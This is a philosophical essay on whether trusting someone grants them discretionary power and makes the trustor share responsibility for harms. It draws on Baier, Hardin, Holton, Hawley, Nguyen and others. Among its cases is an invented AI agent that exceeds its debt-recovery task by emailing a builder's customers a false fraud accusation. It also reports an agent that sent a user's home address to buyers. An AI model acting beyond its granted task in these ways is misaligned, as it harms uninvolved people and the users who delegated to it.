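# Trust as a grant of power, and the responsibility of those who give it

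## The argument from trust to responsibility

Trust is an attitude towards a person or organisation that one depends on for something that matters, and it carries some risk that they will fail. Most philosophical work on trust is about the relationship between the trustor, who trusts, and the trustee, who is trusted, including when trust is reasonable and why its failure feels like betrayal. But trust also affects people outside that relationship. Someone who hires, uses, pays for or recommends a person or organisation may help them harm others. Whether the person who helped is then responsible for the harm is an old question in ethics and law, and it now arises for people who use AI products.

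A warm, trusting relationship can still serve bad ends. The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out in *Trust* (1991) that the members of a death squad may be wholly trustworthy towards one another, and that their trust makes the squad work better. A further argument is that trusting a party means judging it worthy of power, that acting on this judgement gives it power, and that whoever gives power is partly responsible for how it is used, so the trustor shares responsibility for the result.

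### Three cases

A homeowner goes abroad for two weeks and leaves the house keys with an acquaintance, who is to feed the cat and deal with whatever comes up. One dry, windy evening the acquaintance lights a barbecue against the fence, and the fire destroys the workshop of a neighbour who had no say in who got the keys.

In the next case, a user gives an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, access to an email account and a payment card. The user asks it to recover money from a builder who left a job unfinished. The agent buys a list of the builder's other customers and emails them all to say the builder is a fraud. The accusation is false, and the builder loses two contracts.

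In the last case, a subscriber pays an AI company every month for a chatbot, mostly to help with letters. The company also supplies its models to an army, which uses them to help choose targets, and one of the army's strikes kills civilians. The subscriber knew of the army contract from the news and kept paying. In a variant, the subscriber also recommends the chatbot in public. This is an endorsement, which means telling others they may trust or support a party.

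All three are invented, but products with the agent's powers are on sale. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, they can work with more than 4,000 apps and have built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own rules. The nearest real incident involved Muse, Meta's rival agent. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that the YouTuber Matt Robb asked Muse to help sell some items online, and that it sent his home address to everyone who had made an offer. That harm fell on the user, whereas in the builder's case it falls on someone who never agreed to deal with an agent.

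The cases differ in ways that matter later. The sitter is a person who could have lit the barbecue elsewhere, and the harm arose from the free use of the house that the owner had granted. The agent is software that a company built and keeps running. Someone who says they trust an AI agent may mean the software alone or the whole system, which includes the people and organisations that run it. The subscriber entrusted the company with some letters and had no dealings with the army.

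### The four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. To trust a party with a matter is to judge that the party deserves discretionary power over it.
2. Acting on that judgement gives the party power or helps it keep power.
3. Whoever knowingly gives a party power, or helps it keep power, shares responsibility for what the party foreseeably does with it.
4. So users and endorsers who act on trust share responsibility for the outcomes.

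Step 1 is a claim about what trust is, and step 2 is a claim about the effects of acting on it. Step 3 is a moral principle that does not mention trust, so it applies equally to a customer who dislikes a company but buys from it because there is no other seller. Any act that gives a party power or helps it keep power is a grant of power, whether or not the actor trusts the party. Trust is one motive for making such grants, and step 4 applies the principle to people who have that motive. The two qualifying words in step 3 also limit the conclusion. If the house had burned because of a wiring fault that nobody could have suspected, the argument would not apply to the owner.

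### Reliance and discretion

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, with no further attitude towards it. Richard Holton's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, is that relying on an event means planning on its happening. A person can do this while doubting that it will happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the weather and chairs as examples of things people rely on, and many philosophers deny that anyone trusts a chair. Philosophers usually take trust to be reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Karen Jones holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, including artificial ones. In Step 1, the proposed factor is the judgement that the other party deserves discretionary power.

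Discretionary power is the ability to decide for oneself how to handle a matter that affects others. The term comes from Baier, who holds that to trust someone is to give them such power. The house-sitter has a good deal of it, and can decide whether a dripping tap needs a plumber, whether the cat needs a vet, and whether to use the garden. A sitter with a written timetable and orders to phone before doing anything not on it would have very little, though the owner would still rely on the sitter to turn up.

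With AI agents, a permission setting can make the same difference. Robb chose "allow always" when "allow one time" was also available, and wrongly believed that the agent would check back before sharing the address. The narrower setting would have left the later decisions to Robb. Users seem to care about keeping such decisions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they gave it wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible that other people would see. Afterwards, they objected more to unauthorised action than to wrong output.

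The phrase "with a matter" in step 1 limits the claim, since someone may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to mind a child. Trust can also be limited within a single matter. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* advises users to tell the agent that a budget is a spending ceiling, not permission to buy. A user who sets a $100 limit for a coffee maker has handed over the search, and perhaps the choice of model, but has kept the decision whether to buy.

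Step 1 therefore raises two questions. The first is whether trust consists in giving discretion or in something that merely tends to go with it. The second is whether a person who gives discretion must also think that the recipient deserves it. The desert claim is the view that they must. Baier's formula does not include desert, so this claim needs separate support.

### Ability and power over people

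"Power" has two common meanings in political theory, and the word could have either in this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) distinguishes power to do something, which is an ability or capacity, from power over someone, which is a relation between people. Hanna Pitkin defended the first meaning partly from etymology, since the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere* both mean to be able. In Robert Dahl's definition of the second, which is the best known, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Steven Lukes (1974) thought that this definition and its rivals shared a broader underlying idea, that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests.

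The keys give the sitter the ability to come and go, use the garden and light a fire in it. Whether they also give the sitter power over the neighbour depends on the definition. Under Dahl's definition they do not, because the sitter cannot make the neighbour do anything. Under Lukes's, read literally, the sitter exercises power over the neighbour when the workshop burns. In the subscriber's case, the two meanings of power apply to different parties. Monthly payments help the company keep building models, which is an ability, but the army has the power over the people in the target area.

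Theorists disagree about how deep the division between "power to" and "power over" goes. Lukes came to treat power over others as one kind of ability, the ability to impose one's will, while Pitkin thought the two concepts fundamentally different. *Power to and power over* (2012) argues that they are two aspects of the same social facts. The argument from trust does not depend on settling this dispute, but "power" must keep the same meaning from step 1 to step 3. The natural choice is discretionary power, the ability to make decisions that affect other people, which a party can have without being able to command anybody.

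Step 2 therefore depends on which acts give a party discretionary power or help it keep that power, and to what extent. Handing over keys and ticking a permission box do so directly. Paying for a subscription or praising a product does so indirectly, if at all, through the company's income and reputation.

### Causing a harm, and three ways of being responsible for it

Step 3 depends on the meaning of "responsibility", a word with several senses that people easily confuse. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, gives the example of a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The guest is responsible in the sense of having caused the breakage. But a host who asks who is responsible usually also wants to know whose fault it was, and perhaps who will pay for the vase.

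Causing is the easiest of these to establish. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, uses a test under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. It need not be the only cause or the most important one. By that test, the owner helped to cause the fire by handing over the keys, because the barbecue, the dry fence and the wind were enough to produce it only in combination with that act. The wind was also a cause by this test, and because so many things qualify, being a cause settles little about who should answer for the fire.

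Three further senses are at stake in the argument. Blame is deserved criticism for what happened. Liability is owing compensation for it. Duty looks forward, to what somebody has to do from now on. Each of them can come apart from causing the harm:

- **Blame.** Someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion, having had no reason to expect one. In this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, the person plainly caused the explosion but may deserve no blame for it.
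- **Liability.** A delivery firm chooses and trains its drivers with care, and one of them carelessly injures a cyclist on the job. The driver did the injuring, but the law may make the firm pay. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.
- **Duty.** A passer-by sees the neighbour's workshop on fire. The passer-by had no part in starting it and still ought to call the fire brigade.

The owner's responsibility could differ under each heading. An owner who had excellent references for the sitter might deserve no blame but could still owe the neighbour money, depending on local law. An owner who hears of the fire and will be away for another week has to decide whether the sitter should keep the keys, regardless of blame or liability.

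Public statements about AI agents often leave unclear what "responsibility" means. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns "ultimate responsibility" for an agent to its owner. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advised people to give ChatGPT agent only the access a task required. The Decoder's report on this advice, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, concluded that responsibility for any exposed data would fall on the user, not the company. Either statement could mean that the owner or user deserves criticism, must bear any losses, or ought to monitor the agent. A user might accept a duty to monitor the agent but reject the criticism and the liability for losses.

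The qualifying words in step 3 fit blame best. Porter and colleagues hold that an outcome is morally attributable to a person only if the person helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame also requires a failure to meet a moral duty or a standard of care towards others. They assume that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because such systems cannot choose to act otherwise. Nor can AI systems be legally responsible, since no legal system recognises them as legal persons. If Porter and colleagues are right, any responsibility for the agent's emails to the builder's customers lies with people and institutions, including the user and the company.

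According to step 3, the giver of power *shares* responsibility but does not necessarily bear it alone. The difference can be large in practice. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability, although Porter and colleagues note that there were also well-documented engineering failures. Extending responsibility to users does not by itself reduce the responsibility of companies or determine how large anyone's share is.

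Most of the difficulty in the argument is in step 3. Law and ethics already have rules for people who authorise others to act for them, but it is uncertain how far those rules extend to software. Experiments can show how people actually assign blame when someone hands over a task, though the results may not match the rules. The subscriber did not authorise anything military, so the case against the subscriber has to rest on complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. It also has to answer the objection that the company would have supplied the army even without this one customer.

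Step 4 follows if the other three hold, but only for people with no excuse. For example, the owner may have been deceived about the sitter, the user may have misread a permission setting, as Robb did, or the subscriber may need the chatbot for work. Excuses like these can remove blame, but the person may still have something to do, such as taking back the keys or writing to the builder's customers to correct the accusation.

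## Trust as giving someone discretion

Nobody can look after everything they care about alone. People sometimes depend on others to care for their health, their children, their reputation or an empty house, and anyone in a position to look after these things can also damage them. Annette Baier based her account of trust on this fact in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She thought moral philosophers had written a great deal about contracts and promises but strangely little about trust, and her paper did much to start the present debate.

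Baier first defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's ill will, or lack of goodwill, without expecting either. Trust differs from reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep those habits for their sake. Shoppers who keep buying food after a poisoning scare may be counting on security guards to frighten poisoners away and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect profits. For Baier, they are then relying on fear and self-interest, and they trust the shopkeeper only to the extent that they also count on the shopkeeper not wanting customers to come to harm.

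### Discretion and the delayed account

This definition covers vulnerability but not what the trustor gives. Baier adds this by treating trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B is supposed to take care of C, which nearly always requires judgement.

A reviewer of the paper suggested a counterexample in which parents send a child to post a letter in the box on the corner, and seem to trust the child without giving any discretion. Baier replied that the authorities in Washington sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day as a security precaution. A child who found the box sealed would have to do something sensible, such as bringing the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge. Even a simple errand may call for discretion if something unexpected happens.

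The thing entrusted also limits the discretion. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because it would look better that way has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the intention was kind. A friend who hears about someone's troubles may decide how to respond, and perhaps when to mention them to others, but usually may not try to solve them without asking. Baier thinks normal people can pick up the cues that mark these limits.

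The user asked the AI agent to recover money from the builder, and emailing the builder's other customers seems to exceed the limits of that task, much like painting the nursery purple. But the email account didn't enforce those limits, so the agent could do more than the user had trusted it to do. A person can give someone a lot of power while trusting them with only a small matter.

In Baier's 1991 lectures, to trust is to let the other party decide how best to advance one's welfare on some matter, and also "to delay the accounting for a while". The trustor waits to see how things turn out and, if the first news is bad, gives the trustee the benefit of the doubt. However much checking trust allows, some delay is unavoidable, since someone who has to justify every decision in advance is not really making the decisions.

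The delay also creates the special danger of trust, because a trustee can misuse discretion and hide it, or pass the result off as an honest mistake. A plumber who has done a careless job can say that the pipes were in worse condition than they looked. The customer hired a plumber because they don't know plumbing, so they cannot easily tell whether this is true. Baier describes this as vulnerability to harm that the trustor has not yet noticed. She does not think people can remove the danger and keep the benefit, because both come from the trustee's freedom to decide.

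Because trust involves discretion, Baier denies that people trust, in this sense, someone who merely follows a fixed rule. Suppose a man has given his bank a standing order to send the same flowers on the same birthday every year. Baier thinks anyone who said "I can trust him to remember my birthday" would be speaking ironically, if not sourly. She also describes a university administrator who meets every budget crisis by cutting all departments equally, whatever their needs and whatever they received before. The administrator has discretion but uses it to avoid deciding anything. Baier considers such people unsuitable recipients of trust.

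Baier also discusses a John Updike story in which a father persuades his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool and then fails to catch him. The father pulls the boy out, and the mother slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother. If trust were confidence that someone will do the right thing when prompted, the mother would deserve it more. Baier compares her to a well-programmed robot, because anyone could count on her to attack whoever endangered her child. The father used his discretion badly, but he acted out of affection, and Baier finds the boy's forgiveness understandable.

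The contrast between judgement and rules works well for birthdays and budgets, but less well for a pharmacist, whose customers mostly want the rules followed exactly. A thoughtful pharmacist may choose to follow them, so predictable behaviour does not by itself show that judgement is missing. Baier's view can allow for this if the test is whether the trustee would depart from the rule for a good reason.

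### The enterprise that trust serves

None of this makes trust good in itself. In Baier's example, the members of a death squad may be sensible to trust one another, at least for a while. She concludes that when an enterprise is evil, the trust that improves its workings is evil too, and decent people will want to destroy that trust. People should therefore examine the enterprise itself before asking whether trust within it is well placed.

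Her other examples are less extreme. Marriage serves a worthwhile purpose in the care of children, but wives have long been exploited even when they and their husbands trusted each other. A firm may treat its workers like family and still underpay them. In such cases the friendliness is real and pleasant, which is partly why the exploitation can go unnoticed for so long.

The advice to examine the enterprise fills a gap in Baier's earlier paper, where she proposed a test for whether a trust relationship is morally decent. The relationship fails to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about the reliance. A marriage fails the test if the husband counts on his wife's fear, because a wife of normal pride who discovered this would look for ways to escape his threats. It also fails if the wife counts on her husband's gullibility. Love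 and professional pride normally survive such a discovery.

A death squad could pass Baier's test. If its members rely on one another's loyalty and shared commitment to the cause, learning this will only bring them closer. One of Baier's own doubts about the test was that it looks at trust between two parties at a time and ignores the network of relationships around them. The test therefore leaves out what the squad does to its victims.

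The enterprise check does take the victims into account, but it requires deciding where an enterprise begins and ends. The chatbot subscriber might say the enterprise is writing letters, which is harmless. A critic of the company might say it is the company's whole business, including its work for the army. Baier speaks of the enterprise in which the trusting and trusted parties are involved, but this phrase does not settle whether a customer is involved in everything a company does.

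Trust can also implicate the person who gives it in another's wrongdoing without giving anyone power. Thomas Simpson, in *Trust: A Philosophical Study* (2023), imagines someone with good reason to ally with a ruthless politician to pursue a worthwhile policy. Trusting her might make that person complicit in her habitual wrongdoing, because it dignifies her and signals that all is well. The complicity in this example comes from the respect that trust expresses, and it would arise even if the politician gained no power from the alliance.

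### Beliefs about motives

Andrew Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, calls accounts like Baier's the "reliance plus" view and treats it as the dominant one, although he rejects it. Its supporters disagree mainly about whether the factor added to reliance is goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. These objections count against goodwill but not against the idea that trust gives someone discretion, since the patient who trusts a doctor's professionalism still lets the doctor decide on the treatment.

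The political theorist Russell Hardin replaced goodwill with self-interest in his account of trust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, trustworthy people want their relationship with the trustor to continue, which gives them a reason to include the trustor's interests in their own. Trust is then a belief, and in a passage that Simpson quotes, Hardin equates "I trust you" with "I believe you are trustworthy."

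The trustor has some leverage on this account, since the trustee values the relationship and could lose it. But the trustor can use that leverage only against conduct they know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has an interest in maintaining the relationship and looks after most of their interests, so on Hardin's view he counts as trustworthy. The women would disagree if they knew his reason. He can ignore their interest in not being objectified because they cannot see him do it, which is the danger Baier had associated with hidden uses of discretion.

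Karen Jones's early account (1996) stayed closer to Baier. On her view, to trust someone is to be optimistic about their goodwill and to expect that the thought of being counted on will move them favourably. Jones added the expectation to explain why trust can be unwelcome. Few people mind being thought kind, but a person may well mind when an acquaintance starts to count on them. Jones later gave up the view because it leaves out much ordinary trust if "goodwill" means friendly feeling, and if the word is broad enough to include conscientiousness, it means little more than having some positive motive.

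Optimism differs from a grant of power because a person can be optimistic about a neighbour's goodwill for twenty years without ever asking the neighbour for anything. On Jones's early view, therefore, trust makes people readier to give discretion, but they may never have occasion to do so.

### Expectations and commitments

On Holton's own account, the trustor relies on the trustee from a participant stance, treating them as a person responsible for their actions, and is ready to feel betrayed if the trustee fails. Someone who merely relies on an alarm clock takes no such stance towards it. The trustor does not have to believe anything in particular about the trustee's motives.

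In one of Holton's cases, a shopkeeper lets a man convicted of petty theft work the till. She has good reason to think he may steal. But if everyone acted on that reason, his past would shut him out of society for good, and she is committed to leaving him a way back. She gives him power over her money without first concluding that he is honest. If this is trust, people can decide to give it, and the decision can go beyond the evidence.

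Critics have argued that the participant stance is too weak to explain betrayal. In an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, her partner comes to rely on her to make dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person, yet he need not trust her to make dinner, and if she doesn't make it, he has no reason to feel betrayed. He may know that she does not want dinner to become a matter of trust. Jones and Philip Nickel also objected that Holton had not explained what makes feeling betrayed a fitting reaction, since a trustee may fail by accident.

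Hawley answers that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. She has made no commitment to cook every night, so she betrays nobody when she doesn't. The commitment may be explicit or implicit, and the trustee's motive for meeting it does not matter. The trustee need not have made it to the trustor. For example, a parent can trust a friend to keep a promise to take their daughter home from a party, even if the friend did not make the promise to the parent.

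The lift home is a problem for the argument from trust to responsibility. The parent trusts the friend with something important, but the daughter is the one who accepted the offer and will get into the car, and the parent may have had no part in the arrangement. So a person can evidently trust someone with power that somebody else gave them.

Hawley and Baier also differ about how much the trustee is free to decide. For Hawley, acting in accordance with a commitment is enough to be trustworthy in that matter. Baier imagines a friend who leaves a suddenly sick mother alone to keep a promise to help Baier move house. Baier would accept no more promises from this friend, because she expects people she trusts to judge well when to keep their word, and this friend judged poorly.

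A case from Kirton supports Baier here. A navy veteran recalled being in the water after his ship sank, with other enlisted men who were struggling to stay afloat while the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and felt betrayed when they followed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case suggests that we can trust people to do something they haven't committed to doing. The veteran was also trusting the rescuers to use their discretion against a rule.

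Nickel (2007) argues that when we trust someone to do something, we ascribe to them an obligation to do it. This account fits trust between strangers. A tourist who asks a passer-by for directions can think the passer-by ought to answer honestly without supposing that the passer-by feels any affection or has anything to gain. The passer-by has the power to send the tourist the wrong way but, in the tourist's view, no right to do so. Critics reply that the account moralises trust too much, because people seem able to trust others without supposing that morality requires anything of those they trust.

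### Trust that changes the trustee

Philip Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, describes trust as a way of influencing the trustee's character and motives, which the accounts so far take more or less as given. The trustor relies on someone and lets them see it, expecting this to give them more reason, and more motive, to prove reliable. This can work because the trustee is already trustworthy and responds to being needed. It can also work on someone who wants to be well thought of, because an act of trust offers them the trustor's good opinion, which they can lose.

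Victoria McGeer, who has developed the idea with Pettit, gives the example of parents who trust their teenage children with the house or the car. The parents believe that the children may well abuse the trust, but hope it will make them more responsible in time. The parents give them discretion, and so power, over the house or car, while also trying to influence how the children use it. This kind of trust therefore gives the trustor some power over the trustee as well.

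Trust has this influence only if the trustee knows about it. Baier thinks people can trust others who don't know they are trusted, and most customers of a large company trust its staff in this way. Their individual trust can hardly weigh on anyone's conscience, though the company may respond to what it learns about its customers as a group.

### Trust in things that decide nothing

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen departs further from Baier by arguing that people can trust objects. For Nguyen, to trust X to do P is to have an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. The trustor is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P and to deflect questions about that acceptance, but can still reconsider if the evidence is strong enough.

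The main example is rock climbing. A novice may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use but still keep testing the rope and worrying about it. The novice relies on the rope completely but does not trust it. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought and can concentrate on the climb. People who have been through an earthquake describe losing this kind of trust. They still rely on the ground, since they have no choice, but can no longer take it for granted.

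Nguyen reports a similar change after a head-on car crash. Nguyen still relied on other drivers and had the same opinion of the average driver's goodwill, but was now constantly suspicious while driving. If that description is accurate, neither reliance nor beliefs about other people's motives can explain the trust that the crash destroyed.

One could object that trust in a product is really trust in the people who made it, and Sanford Goldberg has defended a similar view. Nguyen answers that a climber with an old rope wants to know what that rope has been through, which has little to do with the manufacturer's intentions. Nguyen adds that the builders of machine-learning systems often do not understand how they work inside, so trust in the builders cannot fully explain trust in the systems.

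If Nguyen is right that we can trust a rope, then not all trust gives someone discretion, since a rope makes no decisions. Nguyen describes the unquestioning attitude as lowering the barriers of monitoring and checking and letting something play a direct part in one's own thinking and action. But if that thing can make decisions, its decisions take effect without anyone checking them. Matt Robb's choice of "allow always" had this result when the agent sent out his address, although Robb had not fully adopted this attitude, since he expected the agent to check with him first.

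Nguyen presents this as one form of trust among others, and several philosophers think no single account will cover them all. Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, calls trust an ambiguous and contested concept and says philosophers have found no analysis that suits everyone's intuitions. Simpson argues that people use the word inventively and that it is a mistake to search for the one true attitude. Friends, for instance, may trust each other without any particular task in mind. Baier later accepted something similar, writing that an adequate account must also cover merely feeling safe among other people. Her discretion view is best understood as an account of trusting someone *with* something, which is the kind of trust step 1 describes.

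### Trust as an alternative to power

An apparently opposite view is that trust is an alternative to power. A person who can force others to do something, or can do it without them, doesn't need to trust anybody. Someone who trusts gives up that control and accepts having to depend on others. On this view trust is associated with weakness, so it sounds odd to call trusting a way of giving others power.

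The two views are compatible because they refer to different people's power. Those who contrast trust with power mean the trustor's power over the trustee, while Baier means the trustee's power over things the trustor cares about. When the homeowner gives up control of the house for two weeks, the sitter gains it, so both descriptions fit the same event.

Baier describes how the two kinds of power trade off. Her example is an old-style husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife. If he comes to think that only fear of punishment keeps her at her duties, he has stopped trusting her and is relying on his advantage over her. Baier says he would then be sensible to reduce her discretion almost to nothing, since she could use it to bring up the children against his wishes or to shift the balance of power in her favour. Without trust, he can no longer leave her free and has to supervise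 her as well as threaten her.

In most relationships, the trustor relies on power for some things and trust for others. A university can dismiss its president, which gives the president a reason to behave, but nobody can audit every decision a president makes. The university has to trust the president with the decisions it doesn't examine. Someone who hires a builder likewise checks some parts of the work and trusts the builder with the rest.

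Trusting someone may also enable the trustor to do more. Simpson calls trust an "agency multiplier", comparing it to artillery and engineers, which armies call force multipliers because money spent on them may add as much fighting power as five times that amount spent on combat troops. Similarly, people who trust well get much more done than they could alone. For example, the homeowner can go on holiday, and the user of an AI agent can have the afternoon free.

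Simpson also thinks that trust often works better than force or deceit. A victim who sees through a trick or finds a way to escape a threat has no further reason to cooperate, whereas someone who has accepted a trust may keep to it when circumstances change. Threats also require people to watch for disobedience and punish it, work that produces nothing else. But trust doesn't always have this advantage, since, as Simpson acknowledges, authoritarian regimes and abusive relationships can last a long time.

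### Step 1 without the word "deserves"

Without the word "deserves", step 1 is close to Baier's view that trusting someone means giving them discretionary power. This describes many cases well, but trusting and giving discretion can each occur without the other.

People often give discretion without trust. Baier mentions parents who have grown suspicious of day-care centres but must go on using them. The staff have as much discretion over these parents' children as over any others. MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As if trust*, describe a man who lacks sufficient warrant to trust people to finish a job for him in two weeks but acts as if he trusts them. Kirton's explanation is that "trust" refers both to an activity, relying on someone, and to a state of mind, feeling assured about them. A person can therefore trust someone in the first sense while distrusting them in the second.

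People also trust others without having given them any power. The parent in Hawley's example did not arrange the lift. Infants trust their parents, who already had complete power over them. Baier allows for this in the 1991 lectures, describing the trustor as willing "to be or remain" within others' power. John Dunn's *Trust and Political Agency* (2000) also allows for it, since it describes trust as a policy for handling the freedom of others, who may have been free all along.

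A more defensible version of step 1 is that trusting a party with a matter means being *willing* for that party to have discretionary power over it. Most of the accounts above can accept this when the trustee has decisions to make. It does not require a judgement that the trustee deserves the power, though trust may still involve one. The rest of the argument does not need that judgement either, because step 2 can start from acting on a willingness instead, and step 3 does not mention trust.

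Removing "deserves" does not solve a more serious problem. Baier's trustor gives power only over the trustor's own concerns, though these can include other people. A father who leaves his children with their mother has entrusted her with their welfare, and a university's trustees have entrusted its president with decisions that affect thousands of staff and students. But the homeowner never put the neighbour's workshop in the sitter's care. The rival accounts have much the same limit. A sitter could burn down the workshop and still be trustworthy by all three standards, since Hardin's trustee takes the trustor's interests into account, Jones's has goodwill towards the trustor, and Hawley's has a commitment that may concern only the cat.

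The argument extends to the neighbour only if power over one matter also enables a party to affect other matters. This is plainly true of the sitter, who has free use of the house and garden and so could start a fire that spreads. It is also true of the AI agent, because the email account it needed for the user's dispute also allowed it to write to the builder's customers.

It is not true of the subscriber, who trusted the company with some letters. Discretion over those letters gave the company no ability to hurt anyone in a war. If the subscriber helped give the company that ability, they did so through the monthly payments or the public recommendation.

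## Whether trusting means judging that power is deserved

According to the desert claim, a person who trusts must also think the trustee deserves the power they get. None of the accounts of trust described so far includes this condition. Baier comes closest in the 1991 lectures, where she says that trustors are willing to give discretion because they believe, usually implicitly, in the trustee's goodwill and competence. But a passenger may find a stranger on a train kind and capable without thinking the stranger deserves anything.

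Everyday speech gives the claim some support, since people say that a colleague deserves their trust or that a minister doesn't deserve office. But "deserve" can mean several things. A homeowner who says that the house-sitter deserves the keys may be predicting that the sitter will use them well. Or the homeowner may mean that the sitter is competent and honest, and so fit to have them, that the sitter has a right to them, as a lodger with a lease would, or that the sitter has earned them by looking after the cat for three summers.

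One of these judgements is often correct when another is not. The lodger has a right to the keys even if they are careless, and a new sitter with excellent references may be fit for the job without having earned anything from this homeowner. If the desert claim is true, at least one of the judgements must be present whenever somebody trusts. If trusting is simply judging, anyone who makes the relevant judgement should also trust.

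### The burglar and the knave

Many social scientists treat trust as a kind of prediction. *The determinants of trust* quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defined trusting someone as thinking they are likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with them. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), which models people and machines as agents that make promises to one another, calls the morality of trust a "smokescreen" for its practical function. In this model, an agent's trustworthiness is a summary of its past dealings, and trusting it saves the work of checking up on it. Saying that someone deserves power would then mean little more than that their record is good enough for others to stop checking up on them.

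A confident prediction is not enough for trust, however, as Baier's example of Kant and his neighbours showed. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) gives another example, in which a burglar called Stan relies on a homeowner to leave at nine next Monday, as she has every Monday for a month.

Stan's victim doesn't know that he is counting on her. But even when the person does know, and has real discretion, prediction can fall short of trust. In 1751, David Hume described a "sensible knave" who is generally honest, because a good name is profitable, but cheats on the rare occasion when he would gain by it and nobody would find out. Suppose a shop manager knows that a cashier is like this. The cashier's till has balanced every night for three years, and a camera covers it, so the manager confidently predicts that it will balance tonight and leaves the cashier in charge. But the manager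 is relying on the camera and the cashier's good sense, and would not leave the cashier alone with an open safe.

A manager may sincerely trust a cashier who is waiting for a profitable chance to cheat, because until then the cashier's record looks exactly like an honest person's. This is consistent with the claim that trusting someone means judging that they deserve power, since the trustor can judge wrongly. But it makes it harder to say what earning power means. In 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund discovered a back door in xz, a compression program that many Linux systems include. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had put it there after more than two years of useful contributions, which had earned this person the power to publish new versions if people earn power by what they do. If their reasons also matter, Jia Tan probably never earned it, and nobody could have learned this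 from the contributions.

### Trusting a teenager

Therapeutic trust is trust that people give partly to make the trustee more trustworthy. The standard example, from McGeer, is parents who leave their teenage children with the house or the car. Suppose a seventeen-year-old has twice returned the car hours late and once scraped it along a gatepost. The parents lend it for the weekend anyway and say they trust their child to be sensible.

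The parents do not predict that all will go well, and they can hardly think the teenager is reliable yet. The teenager has no right to the car, because it belongs to the parents, and the gatepost incident counts against the teenager having earned the use of it. The parents might say that their child deserves a chance, but they could say the same of any teenager, even one with a worse record, because young people need some responsibility to learn how to handle it. The parents therefore seem to trust without making any of the four judgements, unless a right to power includes every young person's claim to some.

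A defender of the desert claim could reply that the parents don't fully trust the teenager. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, lists purposes like theirs, such as strengthening a relationship, building the other person's self-esteem or sparing their feelings, and adds that the role of parent, teacher or friend may require trust. But like some other philosophers, she thinks that trusting someone involves believing them trustworthy, and the fact that a belief would be good for a relationship is no evidence that it is true. On this view, the parents entrust the car to the teenager without fully trusting the teenager.

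The reply may be right about the word "trust", but it doesn't help the argument from trust to responsibility. The teenager has the car either way, and the neighbours' fences are equally at risk. So what the parents owe the neighbours can't depend on whether their hopes count as trust or as something slightly weaker.

Some evidence suggests that trusting a person conveys a good opinion of them. Neumann, Dweck and Zaki (2023), in *Trust Mindsets*, taught participants that trusting someone praises their moral character, and that the trustee often wants to repay this. Across three studies, participants who adopted this idea trusted more. But people sometimes praise a quality without already believing that the other person has it. A teacher may praise a pupil's patience in the hope of encouraging it, and the parents may be doing something similar with the car.

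### Five dollars for a stranger

Experiments on trust between strangers let researchers compare what people do with what they expect. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer review a series of experiments based on one game. A participant receives $5 and can keep it or hand it to an anonymous partner. If the participant hands it over, the amount grows to $20, and the partner can return $10 or keep everything. The two never meet, and the participant cannot punish a partner who keeps everything.

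In two early studies, participants put the chance that the partner would return the money at 45 and 59 per cent on average. They said they would want odds of 62 and 75 per cent, on average, before staking $5 on a lottery that paid $10. At a 45 per cent chance, handing over the money brings back $4.50 on average, less than the $5 in hand. At 59 per cent it brings back $5.90, but the participants had said they wanted better odds than that. Judging by each participant's two answers, only 30 per cent should have handed over the money, but 64 per cent did so in one study and 56 per cent in the other. The partners were more honest than expected, and 79 and 90 per cent of them chose to give money back.

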